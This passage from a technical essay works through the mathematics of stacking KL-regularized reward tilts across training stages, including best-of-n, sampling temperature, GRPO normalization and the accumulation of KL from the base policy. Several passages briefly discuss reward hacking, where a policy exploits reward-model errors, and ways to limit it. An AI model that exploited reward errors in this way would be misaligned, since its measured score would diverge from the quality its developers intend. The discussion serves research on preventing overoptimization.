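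If the desired total tilt is weaker than the tilt the first stage already applied, no positive β₂ can produce it with the same reward. Raising β₂ only keeps the policy closer to π₁, and an infinite β₂ leaves it at π₁. To reduce the tilt strength from 2 to 1, the second stage would have to optimize −r at β₂ = 1, which would lower approval from 45% to 23%. Returning to an earlier model may be more practical.

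### Stages with different rewards

Suppose the first stage rewards approval, as before, and the second rewards accuracy, which a program checks. Both rewards are 0 or 1, and both stages use β = 0.5. Among the answers people give, 80% of the approved ones and 20% of the others are accurate.

| Policy | Approved | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Human base policy | 10% | 26% |
| After the approval stage | 45% | 47% |
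| After both stages | 69% | 87% |

No tilt by approval alone can produce the last row. Such a tilt treats all approved answers alike, so among them it keeps the human ratio of four accurate answers to one inaccurate answer. After both stages, the ratio is about 30 to 1. The final policy can be described as a tilt by the combined reward r₁ + r₂ at β = 0.5, but this 0.5 is not comparable with the 0.5 of the approval stage because it applies to a different reward. A single effective temperature for r₁ exists only if r₂ equals a constant plus a multiple of r₁ on every answer that people might give.

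It is still possible to ask how much the second stage adds to the first. Write

r₂ = a + c r₁ + e

where c is the covariance of r₁ and r₂ under π_H divided by the variance of r₁ under π_H. This choice of c makes the remainder e uncorrelated with r₁ among human answers, and the constant a gives e an average of zero. The exponent of the final policy becomes, up to a constant,

(1/β₁ + c/β₂) r₁ + e/β₂

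The first term shows how strongly the two stages together optimize r₁. In the example, c = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the tilt strength on approval is 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. The accuracy stage contributes 1.2 of this, more than half of the approval stage's 2, even though its reward doesn't measure approval. Among answers with the same approval, the second term makes accurate ones more likely relative to inaccurate ones by a factor of e² (about 7.39).

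The two terms do not separate perfectly. A tilt of 3.2 on approval alone would raise approval to 73%, but the actual figure is 69%. Because e is uncorrelated with approval, a very small tilt by e leaves the approval rate unchanged, but a stronger one can move it. Here, accurate answers are uncommon among the unapproved ones, so those that are accurate have a large remainder, 0.8, and the exponential weights them heavily.

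If c is negative, the second stage partly reverses the first. This could happen if one reward favours long answers and the next favours short ones. With equal temperatures and c = −1, the r₁ term vanishes, leaving only the remainder. c should be estimated from human answers. Samples from π₁ give the same value when r₁ has only two levels, but may give a different value when it has more.

An earlier stage may also be unknown, as when a developer starts from another company's trained model. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in two simple tasks, one about safety tests and one about physics problems. One of their fits included an extra inverse temperature to account for structure that the starting model already had, possibly from Qwen's own post-training. This applies the rule, but a single number can represent earlier training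 only to the extent that the training shifted the model in the same direction as the new reward.

### Putting the rewards in common units

Temperatures have the same units as rewards, so adding their inverses makes sense only when the rewards share a scale. Suppose one stage scores answers from 0 to 1 and the next uses the same scores multiplied by 10, both with β = 0.5. The second stage is ten times as strong, so the total tilt on the original scale is 2 + 20 = 22, whereas adding the inverse temperatures would give 2 + 2 = 4. The second stage would need β = 5 to match the first.

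Song and Zhu make the conversion explicit by defining β as the KL penalty coefficient divided by the overall scale of the reward. These details are easy to miss. In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a language model graded answers from 1 to 5, and the training code rescaled the grades to a range of 0 to 2. At β = 0.05, the best and worst grades would differ by 40 in the exponent after rescaling, and by 80 without it.

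The safest quantity to compare is the difference in r/β between two answers. This difference has no units and equals the amount a stage adds to the log of the answers' probability ratio. These amounts add across stages, whatever units each reward uses.

### Two pieces of evidence, or one piece counted twice?

In the Bayesian interpretation, the second stage uses the first stage's posterior, π₁, as its prior. Multiplying the likelihoods exp(r₁/β₁) and exp(r₂/β₂) is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. Bissiri and colleagues make a similar assumption, that new data are independent of the information behind the prior.

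In the example, the first update raised approval from 10% to 45%. If a second, independent event also has probability 1 given an approved answer and 0.135 given any other, Bayes' rule raises approval to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.135), or about 86%. But if the second stage reuses the first judgement, there is only one event, and conditioning on it again should change nothing. The correct posterior is still 45%, and updating to 86% counts the same evidence twice.

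Statisticians sometimes count the same data more than once on purpose. *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (2013) describes a method that copies a data set K times and treats the copies as results from K independent experiments. As K grows, the posterior concentrates around the maximum-likelihood estimate. This makes the estimate convenient to compute, but the narrow posterior reflects no new information. Repeatedly reweighting by the same reward likewise concentrates a policy on the answers with the highest reward, including any whose reward is too high.

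In a related but more controversial practice, Bayesian deep learning researchers often sharpened their posteriors by raising them to a power 1/T, with T below 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) compares this to replicating the data set 1/T times, which gives the evidence too much weight. It also sharpens the prior, which stacked tilts leave unchanged. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) argues in response that the extra weight can be justified, because standard image data sets are carefully curated and a model of that curation leads to a likelihood close to the sharpened one. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) finds that sharpening is not needed for near-optimal performance, and attributes its apparent benefit largely to data augmentation, the use of altered copies of training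 images.

By analogy with Aitchison's argument, a second stage could correct a first stage that gave the evidence too little weight. To tell whether 86% is too high, we would need to know how much evidence one approval provides. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that a tilt is an ordinary Bayesian update only when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise probability theory does not determine the temperature, and someone has to choose it. This is the case for most rewards in language model training. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood, and Korbak and colleagues condition on an event whose probabilities are set by definition rather than measured. The objection that a second tilt double-counts evidence is therefore strongest when β is based on how reliable the judgements are. If β only expresses how hard the developer wants to optimize,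 it is more useful to ask whether the developer intended the total tilt.

A second reweighting also amplifies errors in the reward, but less so when the two stages' errors are independent. Suppose each reward equals true quality plus an error, and both stages have the same β. If the stages share one reward, the second doubles the influence of both quality and error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the influence of quality still doubles, but the typical size of the combined error grows only by a factor of 1.41. Two reward models trained on the same raters' comparisons probably fall somewhere in between.

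### What the rule assumes

The derivation requires each stage to reach its ideal policy. If training stops early, the log-ratios still add, because log(π₂/π_H) always equals log(π₂/π₁) + log(π₁/π_H), but each one need not equal r/β plus a constant. Adding the nominal values of 1/β can then overstate the total tilt. In Song and Zhu's main experiments, each round achieved only about a third of its ideal strength.

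Each reward must also be a fixed function of the answer during its stage. A developer may retrain the reward model between stages, but the old and new versions then count as different rewards. A reward that changes with the policy is harder to handle, because the exponent then depends on the path training took.

The two tilts combine only if the second stage uses the first stage's output as its reference. If the second penalty measures distance from π_H instead, the ideal result is π_H tilted by r₂ alone, and the first stage has no effect on it.

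Finally, the penalty must be the ordinary KL divergence. Multiplying exponential weights adds their exponents, but other weights don't combine this way. For example, the product of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂ contains the extra term x₁x₂. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) studies a family of penalties that includes KL as a special case, and finds that under the other penalties, the policy depends on products of value estimates from different rounds as well as on their sum.

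## Which training and sampling steps do not add up this simply?

Reweightings always multiply, but their strengths add only if two conditions hold. The second stage must use the first stage's output as its reference, and the second stage's weight must not depend on the policy it starts from. Several common steps fail one of these conditions.

One example is retraining on answers that people pick from K samples according to Luce's rule. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of this equal a single tilt at β = 1/t, but only in the limit of large K. For a smaller K, the weight on an answer depends on the competing samples, which come from the current policy. In the earlier example with K = 4 and a reward 2 higher for approved answers, one round raised approval from 10% to 25%. Two more rounds raise it to 54% and then 84%. The three rounds add 1.12, 1.24 and 1.48 to the log-odds of approval,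 while an exponential tilt of strength 2 would add 2 each time. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes the same choice rule as a sampling method, soft best-of-n, and cites a proof that its KL divergence from the ideal tilt shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of samples.

Mixing human data into each round changes the result more, because mixing adds probabilities while tilting multiplies them. If half of each round's training data is fresh human writing and the other half comes from the previous policy tilted by λ = 2, approval in the example levels off at 49% instead of approaching 100%. Every human answer also keeps at least half of its original probability, however many rounds there are. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* finds a similar effect when people's tastes shift in response to the model. Whichever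 output has an early advantage eventually takes over if the training data contains only curated model outputs, but a large enough share of reference data leads the system to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

### A penalty towards the human policy

If a reinforcement learning run starts from π₁ but its penalty measures distance from π_H, the optimal policy does not include the first tilt, although some of it may remain if training stops early. In the example with 10% approval, the optimum of a second stage with the same reward and β = 0.5 would leave approval at 45% instead of raising it to 86%.

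Some methods penalize distance from both policies. Let α be the penalty towards π_H and β the penalty towards π₁:

J(π) = E_π[r] − α KL(π ‖ π_H) − β KL(π ‖ π₁)

Collecting everything under one average gives

J(π) = −(α + β) E_π[ log π(y) − (α log π_H(y) + β log π₁(y) + r(y)) / (α + β) ]

As with a single reference, this is a negative multiple of a KL divergence plus a constant, so the best policy is

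π*(y) = π_H(y)^(α/(α+β)) π₁(y)^(β/(α+β)) exp(r(y)/(α+β)) / Z

The first two factors form a geometric mixture of the references, which averages their log-probabilities with weights α/(α+β) and β/(α+β). *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for a fixed reference and the current policy.

Now suppose that π₁ is itself π_H tilted by the same reward with strength λ₁. The mixture keeps a fraction β/(α+β) of that tilt, and the new stage adds 1/(α+β). The total strength is

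λ₂ = (1 + βλ₁) / (α + β)

With α = 0, the total tilt is λ₁ + 1/β, as in the addition rule. With β = 0, it is 1/α, and the first stage has no effect. With λ₁ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the second stage leaves the tilt unchanged at 2.

Subtracting 1/α from both sides shows what happens over many stages:

λ₂ − 1/α = [β/(α+β)] (λ₁ − 1/α)

Each stage shrinks the gap between the total strength and 1/α by the same factor, so the total approaches 1/α and never exceeds it if it starts below. The table compares stages at β = 0.5 with and without an additional penalty of α = 0.25 towards π_H.

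| Stages | Strength, α = 0 | Approved | Strength, α = 0.25 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 45% | 1.33 | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 86% | 2.22 | 51% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 2.81 | 65% |
| 10 | 20 | almost 100% | 3.93 | 85% |

Even a small fixed penalty therefore helps limit total optimization. Without it, the total depends on the number of stages, which developers may not count or report.

He et al. use the fixed reference to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward, and the current policy to keep updates stable. They train the model to imitate its own samples, each weighted by exp(A/(α+β)) × (π_ref/π_t)^(α/(α+β)), where A is the advantage and π_t is the current policy. The second factor gives less weight to answers that earlier rounds have already made more likely, which limits the tilt. Their reference is a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the limit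 applies to the tilt added since then, not to the total tilt from π_H.

A penalty towards a recent policy can also be implicit, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. PPO's implicit penalty controls how fast the policy changes and makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. But its reference keeps moving, so unlike a penalty towards π_H, it does not fix an end point. It also measures KL in the opposite direction, so the formula above does not describe it exactly.

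*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the geometric mixture extends to any number of references, and notes that earlier work had only an approximate solution. If each reference is π_H tilted by its own reward, the mixture is π_H tilted by the weighted average of the references' exponents. Using two heavily optimized models as joint references therefore averages their tilts, whereas training in sequence would add them. The mixture also gives probability zero to any answer that has probability zero under even one reference.

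The same paper solves the problem with the penalty's KL divergence reversed, to KL(π_ref ‖ π). The optimal weight is then β/(c − r(y)), where the constant c depends on the reference. In the 10% example, two such stages with the same reward and β = 0.5 add 2.54 and then 1.36 to the log-odds of approval.

### Filters, top fractions and best-of-n

Applying a fixed pass/fail filter a second time changes nothing, because every remaining answer already passes. But if success depends partly on luck, each round of success conditioning multiplies an action's probability by its success rate, so repeating it does have an effect.

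Repetition also matters when the cutoff for keeping answers is set relative to the current policy's answers. If a developer keeps the best-scoring 10% of human answers, trains a model to reproduce them, and then keeps the best 10% of the model's answers by the same score, the result is the top 1% of human answers. In general, keeping the top fraction q₁ and then the top fraction q₂ keeps the top q₁q₂, provided that the score has no ties. Each surviving answer becomes 1/(q₁q₂) times as likely as it was among people, so the KL divergence from π_H is log(1/q₁) + log(1/q₂). With two 10% cuts, each stage contributes 2.30 nats and the total is 4.61. Researchers call a policy that samples from such a top fraction a quantilizer.

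Best-of-n sampling is a softer form of selection by rank. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(y) be the fraction of human answers that score no higher than y, and assume that the score is continuous. Since F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 among human answers, the chance that all n draws fall below u is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the weight on an answer with rank F(y):

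π₁(y) = π_H(y) × n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

If a second stage draws m answers from π₁ and keeps the best, the chance that its output ranks below u is (uⁿ)ᵐ = uⁿᵐ. So best-of-n followed by best-of-m on the same score equals best-of-nm.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is an exponential tilt. The weight F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) log F(y)), so best-of-n solves the KL-regularized problem with reward log F and temperature 1/(n − 1). Applying best-of-4 twice gives best-of-16, which has a strength of 15, not 3 + 3 = 6. The second stage adds more than the first because it ranks answers against those from π₁, which are already better. An answer with human rank F has rank F⁴ under π₁, so the second stage's reward is log F⁴ = 4 log F, and it adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the first stage's 3.

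The KL divergence from π_H is the average of log(n Fⁿ⁻¹) under the selected distribution. There, log F averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Procedure | KL of each stage (nats) | Sum of stages | Total KL from π_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-4, twice | 0.64 | 1.27 | 1.84 |
| Best-of-4, three times | 0.64 | 1.91 | 3.17 |
| Best-of-2, ten times | 0.19 | 1.93 | 5.93 |

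Each stage's KL is measured from the policy just before it, so the sum of these figures understates the distance from human behaviour. For example, ten rounds of best-of-2 with the same score are equivalent to best-of-1024. The total KL from human behaviour would equal the sum if the stages used scores that were statistically independent of one another among human answers. Best-of-4 on one such score followed by best-of-4 on another gives a total of 1.27 nats.

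Sessa and colleagues use this composition deliberately. Their method trains a model to produce the best-of-n distribution directly, then makes the trained model the new starting point and repeats. A small n limits the sampling needed in each round, while the equivalent n for the whole process grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a summarization experiment, the reward levelled off in runs with a fixed starting point but kept rising in runs with a moving one. Google used a version with n = 2 to train the Gemma 1.1 models. This version updates the starting point continuously, as a running average of the model's weights, so the number of rounds is not well defined.

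The KL formula is exact only for a continuous score. For language models it is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though earlier work often treated it as exact. If every answer has a different score and no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-16 with no answer more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.001 nats. The error can be large when a few answers are common. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

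Ties matter for the same reason. With a reward of 0 or 1 and random choice among tied answers, best-of-4 raises approval from 10% to 34%, at a divergence of 0.22 nats. A second best-of-4 raises approval to 81% and the total divergence to 1.42 nats. The two rounds together are still equivalent to best-of-16, but their divergence is below the 1.84 nats given by the formula. The divergence can never exceed 2.30 nats, which is the value for a filter that keeps only approved answers.

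Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods, so it may not be a reliable way to convert n into an equivalent β when reinforcement learning follows best-of-n. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without raising the score.

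### Sampling temperature

Users can also change a language model's temperature, T, after training. This setting is separate from the β used in training. Sampling divides the model's scores for possible next tokens by T before converting them to probabilities. If temperature is applied to whole answers instead, it raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and normalizes, so a T below 1 makes likely answers more likely.

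If π₁ is π_H tilted by λr, the result is

π₁(y)^(1/T) ∝ π_H(y)^(1/T) exp(λ r(y)/T)

Sampling at T = 0.5 doubles the strength on reward, but it also squares the human probabilities, so the result is not simply a stronger tilt of π_H by r. Tomihari and Sato show that raising a policy to a power is itself KL-regularized reinforcement learning, with the policy's own log-probability as the reward. The power is 1 + 1/β, so sampling at T = 0.5 corresponds to a stage at β = 1 that gives more reward to answers that were already more likely under the policy.

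The order of the steps matters because temperature rescales every term already in the policy. Cooling π_H first and then tilting gives π_H^(1/T) exp(λr), which leaves the reward coefficient at λ. Wang and colleagues write the combined policy this way, with separate exponents for the base and the reward. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) puts both terms inside the power 1/T. The two forms describe the same family of policies, but a reward coefficient from the second has to be divided by T before it is compared with one from the first.

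The effect of cooling also depends on how probability is divided among individual answers. Suppose 10% of human answers are approved, and these are all identical. The table shows the approval rate at T = 0.5 for three ways of dividing the other 90%.

| Unapproved answers | Cooling only | Cool, then tilt by 2 | Tilt by 2, then cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with probability 90% | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| Nine, with 10% each | 10% | 45% | 86% |
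| Ninety, with 1% each | 53% | 89% | 98% |

Cooling alone nearly eliminates the approved answer in the first row, but in the last row it raises approval more than a tilt of 2 would. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain from a slightly higher power depends on the covariance between true reward and log-probability. Papagiannis and colleagues consider a verifier whose score is a linear function of the answer's log-probability. Tilting by that score is then redundant, because changing the temperature has the same effect.

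In practice, temperature applies to one token at a time, which differs from raising the probability of the whole answer to a power. Suppose two first words are equally likely, but the first has only one possible continuation and the second has ten equally likely ones. Token-by-token sampling at T = 0.5 still picks each first word half the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives the first word a weight of 0.5² = 0.25 and the second 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so the first is chosen 91% of the time. Tomihari and Sato prove that the discrepancy depends on how spread out the continuations of each word are. Papagiannis and colleagues find that the two methods give nearly the same results when this spread differs little between the candidate words.

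To change the strength of a tilt without also sharpening the base, one can scale only the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference:

π_s(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [π₁(y)/π_ref(y)]^s

If π₁ is the reference tilted by r/β, the bracket equals exp(r/β) up to a constant, so π_s is the reference tilted by s r/β. Training at temperature β/s would ideally have produced this same policy. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to try out different values of β without retraining. Setting s = 0 gives the reference, s = 1 gives the trained model, and s > 1 gives a stronger tilt than training did. A value between 0 and 1 weakens the tilt, which a further stage with the same reward and a positive β cannot do.

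Liu and colleagues' method runs both models and combines their token scores as s times the trained model's plus (1 − s) times the reference's. This doubles the time and memory needed for sampling. Like ordinary temperature, it works token by token and only approximates the policy for whole answers, although they report that it behaves much like a retrained model. When they asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference complied and the trained model refused. At s = 10, the output still warned against the crime but began to lose coherence.

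Scaling multiplies strengths, so the choice of reference matters here too. Suppose two stages have each applied a tilt of 2, for a total of 4. Doubling the log-ratio to π_H gives a strength of 8. Doubling the log-ratio to π₁ gives 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, because the first stage's tilt is part of the reference and isn't doubled. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reproduce the rescaled distribution and proposes repeating the procedure. If each repetition kept the original reference and used s = 2, the strength would double every time.

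### Rewards divided by their current spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This removes the problem of units, since multiplying every reward by 10 has no effect. But the spread of rewards depends on the policy, so the tilt's exponent does too.

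Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the idealized case, in which rewards are 0 or 1, each round reaches its optimum, and the average and spread come from the previous round's policy. If that policy succeeds with probability p, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 1 between success and failure into 1/√(p(1−p)). The amount that the round adds to the reference's log-odds of success is therefore

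1 / (β√(p(1−p)))

| Success rate of previous policy | Added log-odds at β = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 32 |

The push is weakest at 50% success and grows again as success nears 100%. If the reference moves with the policy, β = 1 and success starts at 10%, the first three rounds add 3.3, 2.3 and 5.8 to the log-odds, raising success to 76%, 97% and 99.99%. The fourth round adds about 100. That figure uses Mroueh's value of 0.00001 for ε, a small constant included under the square root in practice to keep the push finite. With unnormalized rewards, each round would add 1, and success after three rounds would be 69%.

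In Mroueh's analysis, the rounds don't accumulate in the same way, because each one tilts the original reference afresh, with a strength that depends on the previous round's success rate. With β = 1, the success rate rises from 10% to 76%, falls to 53%, and then settles at about 45%. Halving β to 0.5 raises the first round's result to 99%, which makes the next tilt so strong that the success rate stays close to 100%. Mroueh proves that any value at which the process settles is above the reference's success rate, but there can be more than one such value, and the process doesn't always settle.

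Real runs raise success rates less than the ideal formula predicts. Mroueh trained a small Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. With this β, the formula adds at least 20 to the log-odds of success, which makes success almost certain on any problem the reference model sometimes solves. After one pass through the data, the average success rate had risen only from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on some problems approached 100%, others oscillated, and those on problems the reference model never solved barely changed.

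Small groups also limit the push. In a group of eight with one failure, the normalized gap is 2.8, compared with 1.9 for an even split. If all eight answers succeed, every normalized reward is zero, and the group provides no signal. At a success rate of 99%, this happens in about 92% of groups. Rare failures still count for more than they would without normalization, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRAT*. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues divide by the larger of the success and failure rates instead of the standard deviation, which keeps the gap between 1 and 2. A variant called Dr.GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the gap stays at 1 for every success rate. With a KL penalty towards the previous stage's policy, the ideal strengths would then add again.

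## How far does the combined policy move from the human one?

Adding up each tilting stage's KL from its own reference understates the distance from human behaviour, as it does with repeated best-of-n. In the example with 10% approval and two stages at β = 0.5, the stages have KLs of 0.41 and 0.36 nats, which sum to 0.77. The final policy is 1.58 nats from the human base policy, about twice that sum.

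### What a little more tilt costs

Let π_λ be the human base policy tilted by a single reward r with strength λ. The log of an answer's density ratio is λr(y) − ψ(λ), and the KL divergence is the average of this under π_λ. Since the average reward under π_λ is ψ′(λ),

KL(π_λ ‖ π_H) = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ)

Differentiating with respect to λ gives ψ′(λ) + λψ″(λ) − ψ′(λ), which simplifies to λψ″(λ). The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance of the reward under π_λ, written Var_λ(r). A variance is never negative, so KL never falls as λ grows, as Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, also prove. Integrating from λ = 0, where the KL is zero, gives

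KL(π_λ ‖ π_H) = ∫₀^λ t Var_t(r) dt

The rise in average reward has a similar form, because the slope of ψ′ is also the variance:

E_{π_λ}[r] − E_{π_H}[r] = ∫₀^λ Var_t(r) dt

Zhou and colleagues prove both formulas, which differ only by the factor t. At tilt strength t, a small extra gain in reward increases the divergence from the human policy by t nats per unit of reward. The first gains add almost no divergence, while at strength 4 each extra percentage point of approval adds 0.04 nats.

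This explains why stage KLs add up to too little. When a second stage with the same reward uses π₁ as its reference, its own KL is

∫ (t − λ₁) Var_t(r) dt, taken from λ₁ to λ₁ + λ₂

The price starts again from zero, although the policy is already some distance from human behaviour.

For a small tilt, the variance stays close to its starting value V₀. The reward gain is then about λV₀ and the KL about λ²V₀/2, so doubling λ doubles the gain but quadruples the KL. The reversed divergence, KL(π_H ‖ π_λ), has λ − t in place of t and is also about λ²V₀/2 for a small tilt. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that penalizing either direction gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems. It suggests that the run stayed in this small-change range and that the direction might matter in longer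 runs.

### The stage identity

The exact total comes from splitting the log-ratio of each answer:

log(π₂/π_H) = log(π₂/π₁) + log(π₁/π_H)

Averaging under π₂ turns the left side into the total KL and log(π₂/π₁) into the KL of stage two. But the average of log(π₁/π_H) under π₂ is not the KL of stage one, which is an average under π₁. If stage one reached its ideal policy, log(π₁/π_H) equals r₁/β₁ minus a constant. Switching from π₁ to π₂ therefore changes its average by 1/β₁ times the change in average r₁:

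KL(π₂ ‖ π_H) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + KL(π₁ ‖ π_H) + (1/β₁) (E_π₂[r₁] − E_π₁[r₁])

In the example, approval rises by 0.408 during stage two and 1/β₁ is 2, so the cross term is 0.815 nats. This is more than the two stage KLs combined. The three terms add up to 0.361 + 0.408 + 0.815 = 1.584 nats.

Dymetman proves the identity for any distribution in place of π₂, so it still holds if stage two stops early, uses a different reward or has no KL penalty. Only stage one has to be an exact tilt. If it isn't, the cross term is the change in the average of log(π₁/π_H) from π₁ to π₂, which a developer can estimate by computing this log ratio on samples from both distributions.

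When both stages use the same reward, an ideal second stage never lowers the average reward, so the cross term is never negative. When the rewards differ, the cross term depends on how stage two affects r₁. In the earlier example of an approval stage followed by an accuracy stage, the second stage raised approval from 45% to 69%. The stage KLs are 0.41 and 0.35 nats and the cross term is 0.47, for a total of 1.23 nats.

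The cross term is negative when the second reward opposes the first. In the earlier case where a second stage penalized approval at β = 1, approval fell from 45% to 23%. The two stages' KLs are 0.41 and 0.10 nats, but the cross term is −0.44, so the policy ends only 0.07 nats from human behaviour.

If stage two leaves the average of r₁ unchanged, the cross term vanishes and the KLs add. Information theorists call this a Pythagorean theorem because KL then behaves like squared length, which adds when two steps are at right angles. When two steps point in the same direction, the squared length of the combined step is larger than the sum of their squared lengths.

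The same theorem gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on the training history. Let q be any policy with the same average reward as π_λ. Then

KL(q ‖ π_H) = KL(q ‖ π_λ) + KL(π_λ ‖ π_H)

π_λ has the smallest KL divergence from the human policy of any policy with the same average reward. If people give approved answers 10% of the time and a model does so 86% of the time, the model's KL divergence from the human policy is at least 1.58 nats, regardless of the KL logged during training. Any excess over 1.58 nats comes from changes that weren't needed to reach that approval rate.

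### Many small stages

The sum of the stage KLs falls further short of the total KL as the stages get smaller. In the earlier example, sixty stages at β = 10 raise approval from 10% to 98%. Their KLs add up to only 0.044 nats, but the combined policy's KL from the human policy is 2.15 nats. When a fixed total strength λ is split into K equal stages, the stage KLs sum to roughly λ × (reward gain) / (2K). This sum goes to zero as K grows, while the total KL stays the same.

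Reference resets can create this gap within what looks like a single training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically resetting the reference during a run because the KL penalty increasingly dominated the loss and slowed learning. Each reset brings the KL from the reference down to around zero without moving the policy any closer to the base model.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning after pretraining, warns that refreshing the reference changes what the KL measures. If the reference is meant to anchor the policy to the base model, the guide suggests keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly notes that limiting the edits in each round of automated prompt editing does not limit the total change.

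### Three reward distributions

The total exceeds the sum by an amount that depends on how rewards vary among human answers. The table compares three cases, each with two equal stages that use the same reward.

| Reward among human answers | λ per stage | KL of stage 1 | KL of stage 2 | Sum | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, with 10% approved | 2 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
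| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 2.39 |

**Approved or not.** Dymetman gives the KL for a reward of 0 or 1 in closed form. If the approval rate rises from p₀ to p,

KL = p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

As p approaches 1, the KL from the human policy approaches log(1/p₀), the 2.30-nat ceiling reached when only approved answers remain. A third stage at β = 0.5 moves the policy only 0.09 nats from the previous stage's policy and brings the KL from the human policy to 2.15 nats. The KL between stages falls because few unapproved answers are left to suppress, so a developer watching only that number might conclude that little is happening, even though the policy is near the ceiling.

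The ceiling applies only to ideal tilts, which keep the human proportions among approved answers. If training collapses the policy onto one approved answer that people give 0.1% of the time, the KL is log(1000), or 6.9 nats, which is three times the ceiling.

If the reward is standard normal under the human policy, ψ(λ) = λ²/2. Tilting by λ moves the average reward from 0 to λ and leaves the variance at 1, so the KL from the human policy is λ²/2. If each stage applies a tilt of λ = 1, its KL from its own reference is 0.5 nats. After K stages, the total tilt is λ = K and the KL from the human policy is K²/2. After ten stages, the per-stage KLs in the logs therefore sum to 5 nats, but the KL from the human policy is 50 nats.

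*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that many developers adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target. In the normal case, if the reference moves between stages, a target of 0.5 nats produces this sequence. The target limits each stage's KL from its own reference, but not the combined policy's KL from the human policy.

If rewards under the human policy are exponentially distributed, an answer has a reward above x with probability e⁻ˣ, so very high rewards are more common than under a normal distribution. The log-partition function is ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ), and the tilted reward is again exponential, with rate 1 − λ. Two stages, each with λ = 0.4, raise the average reward from 1 to 1.67 and then to 5. The second stage produces almost six times as much KL as the first at the same β, because the first stage increased the variance of the reward.

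No optimal policy exists once the summed λ reaches 1, because the average of exp(λr) among human answers is then infinite and the probabilities can't be normalized. This can happen even if each stage has an optimum on its own. For example, a single stage at λ = 0.6 has an optimum, but it lowers the reward's rate from 1 to 0.4, so a second stage at 0.6 has none. A policy can then always improve its score on the second objective by shifting more probability towards extreme rewards.

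Dymetman points out that a tilt always exists if the number of answers is finite or the reward has an upper limit. Real training usually meets one of these conditions, but the total λ still matters. Suppose the rewards follow the same exponential distribution but cannot exceed some limit. Low rewards are still the most common if the total λ is below 1, but above 1 the most common rewards are those next to the limit, where an imperfect reward model may be least reliable. If the reward has no limit and its upper tail is heavier than exponential, the average of exp(λr) is infinite for every positive λ, so even one stage has no ideal policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not protect against reward errors with tails this heavy.

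### Does the square root of KL add?

When rewards are normally distributed, √KL is λ/√2, so the square roots of the stages' KLs add up exactly to the square root of the combined policy's KL. Early work on reward model overoptimization, in which a policy's measured reward keeps rising while its true quality falls, made the same assumption.

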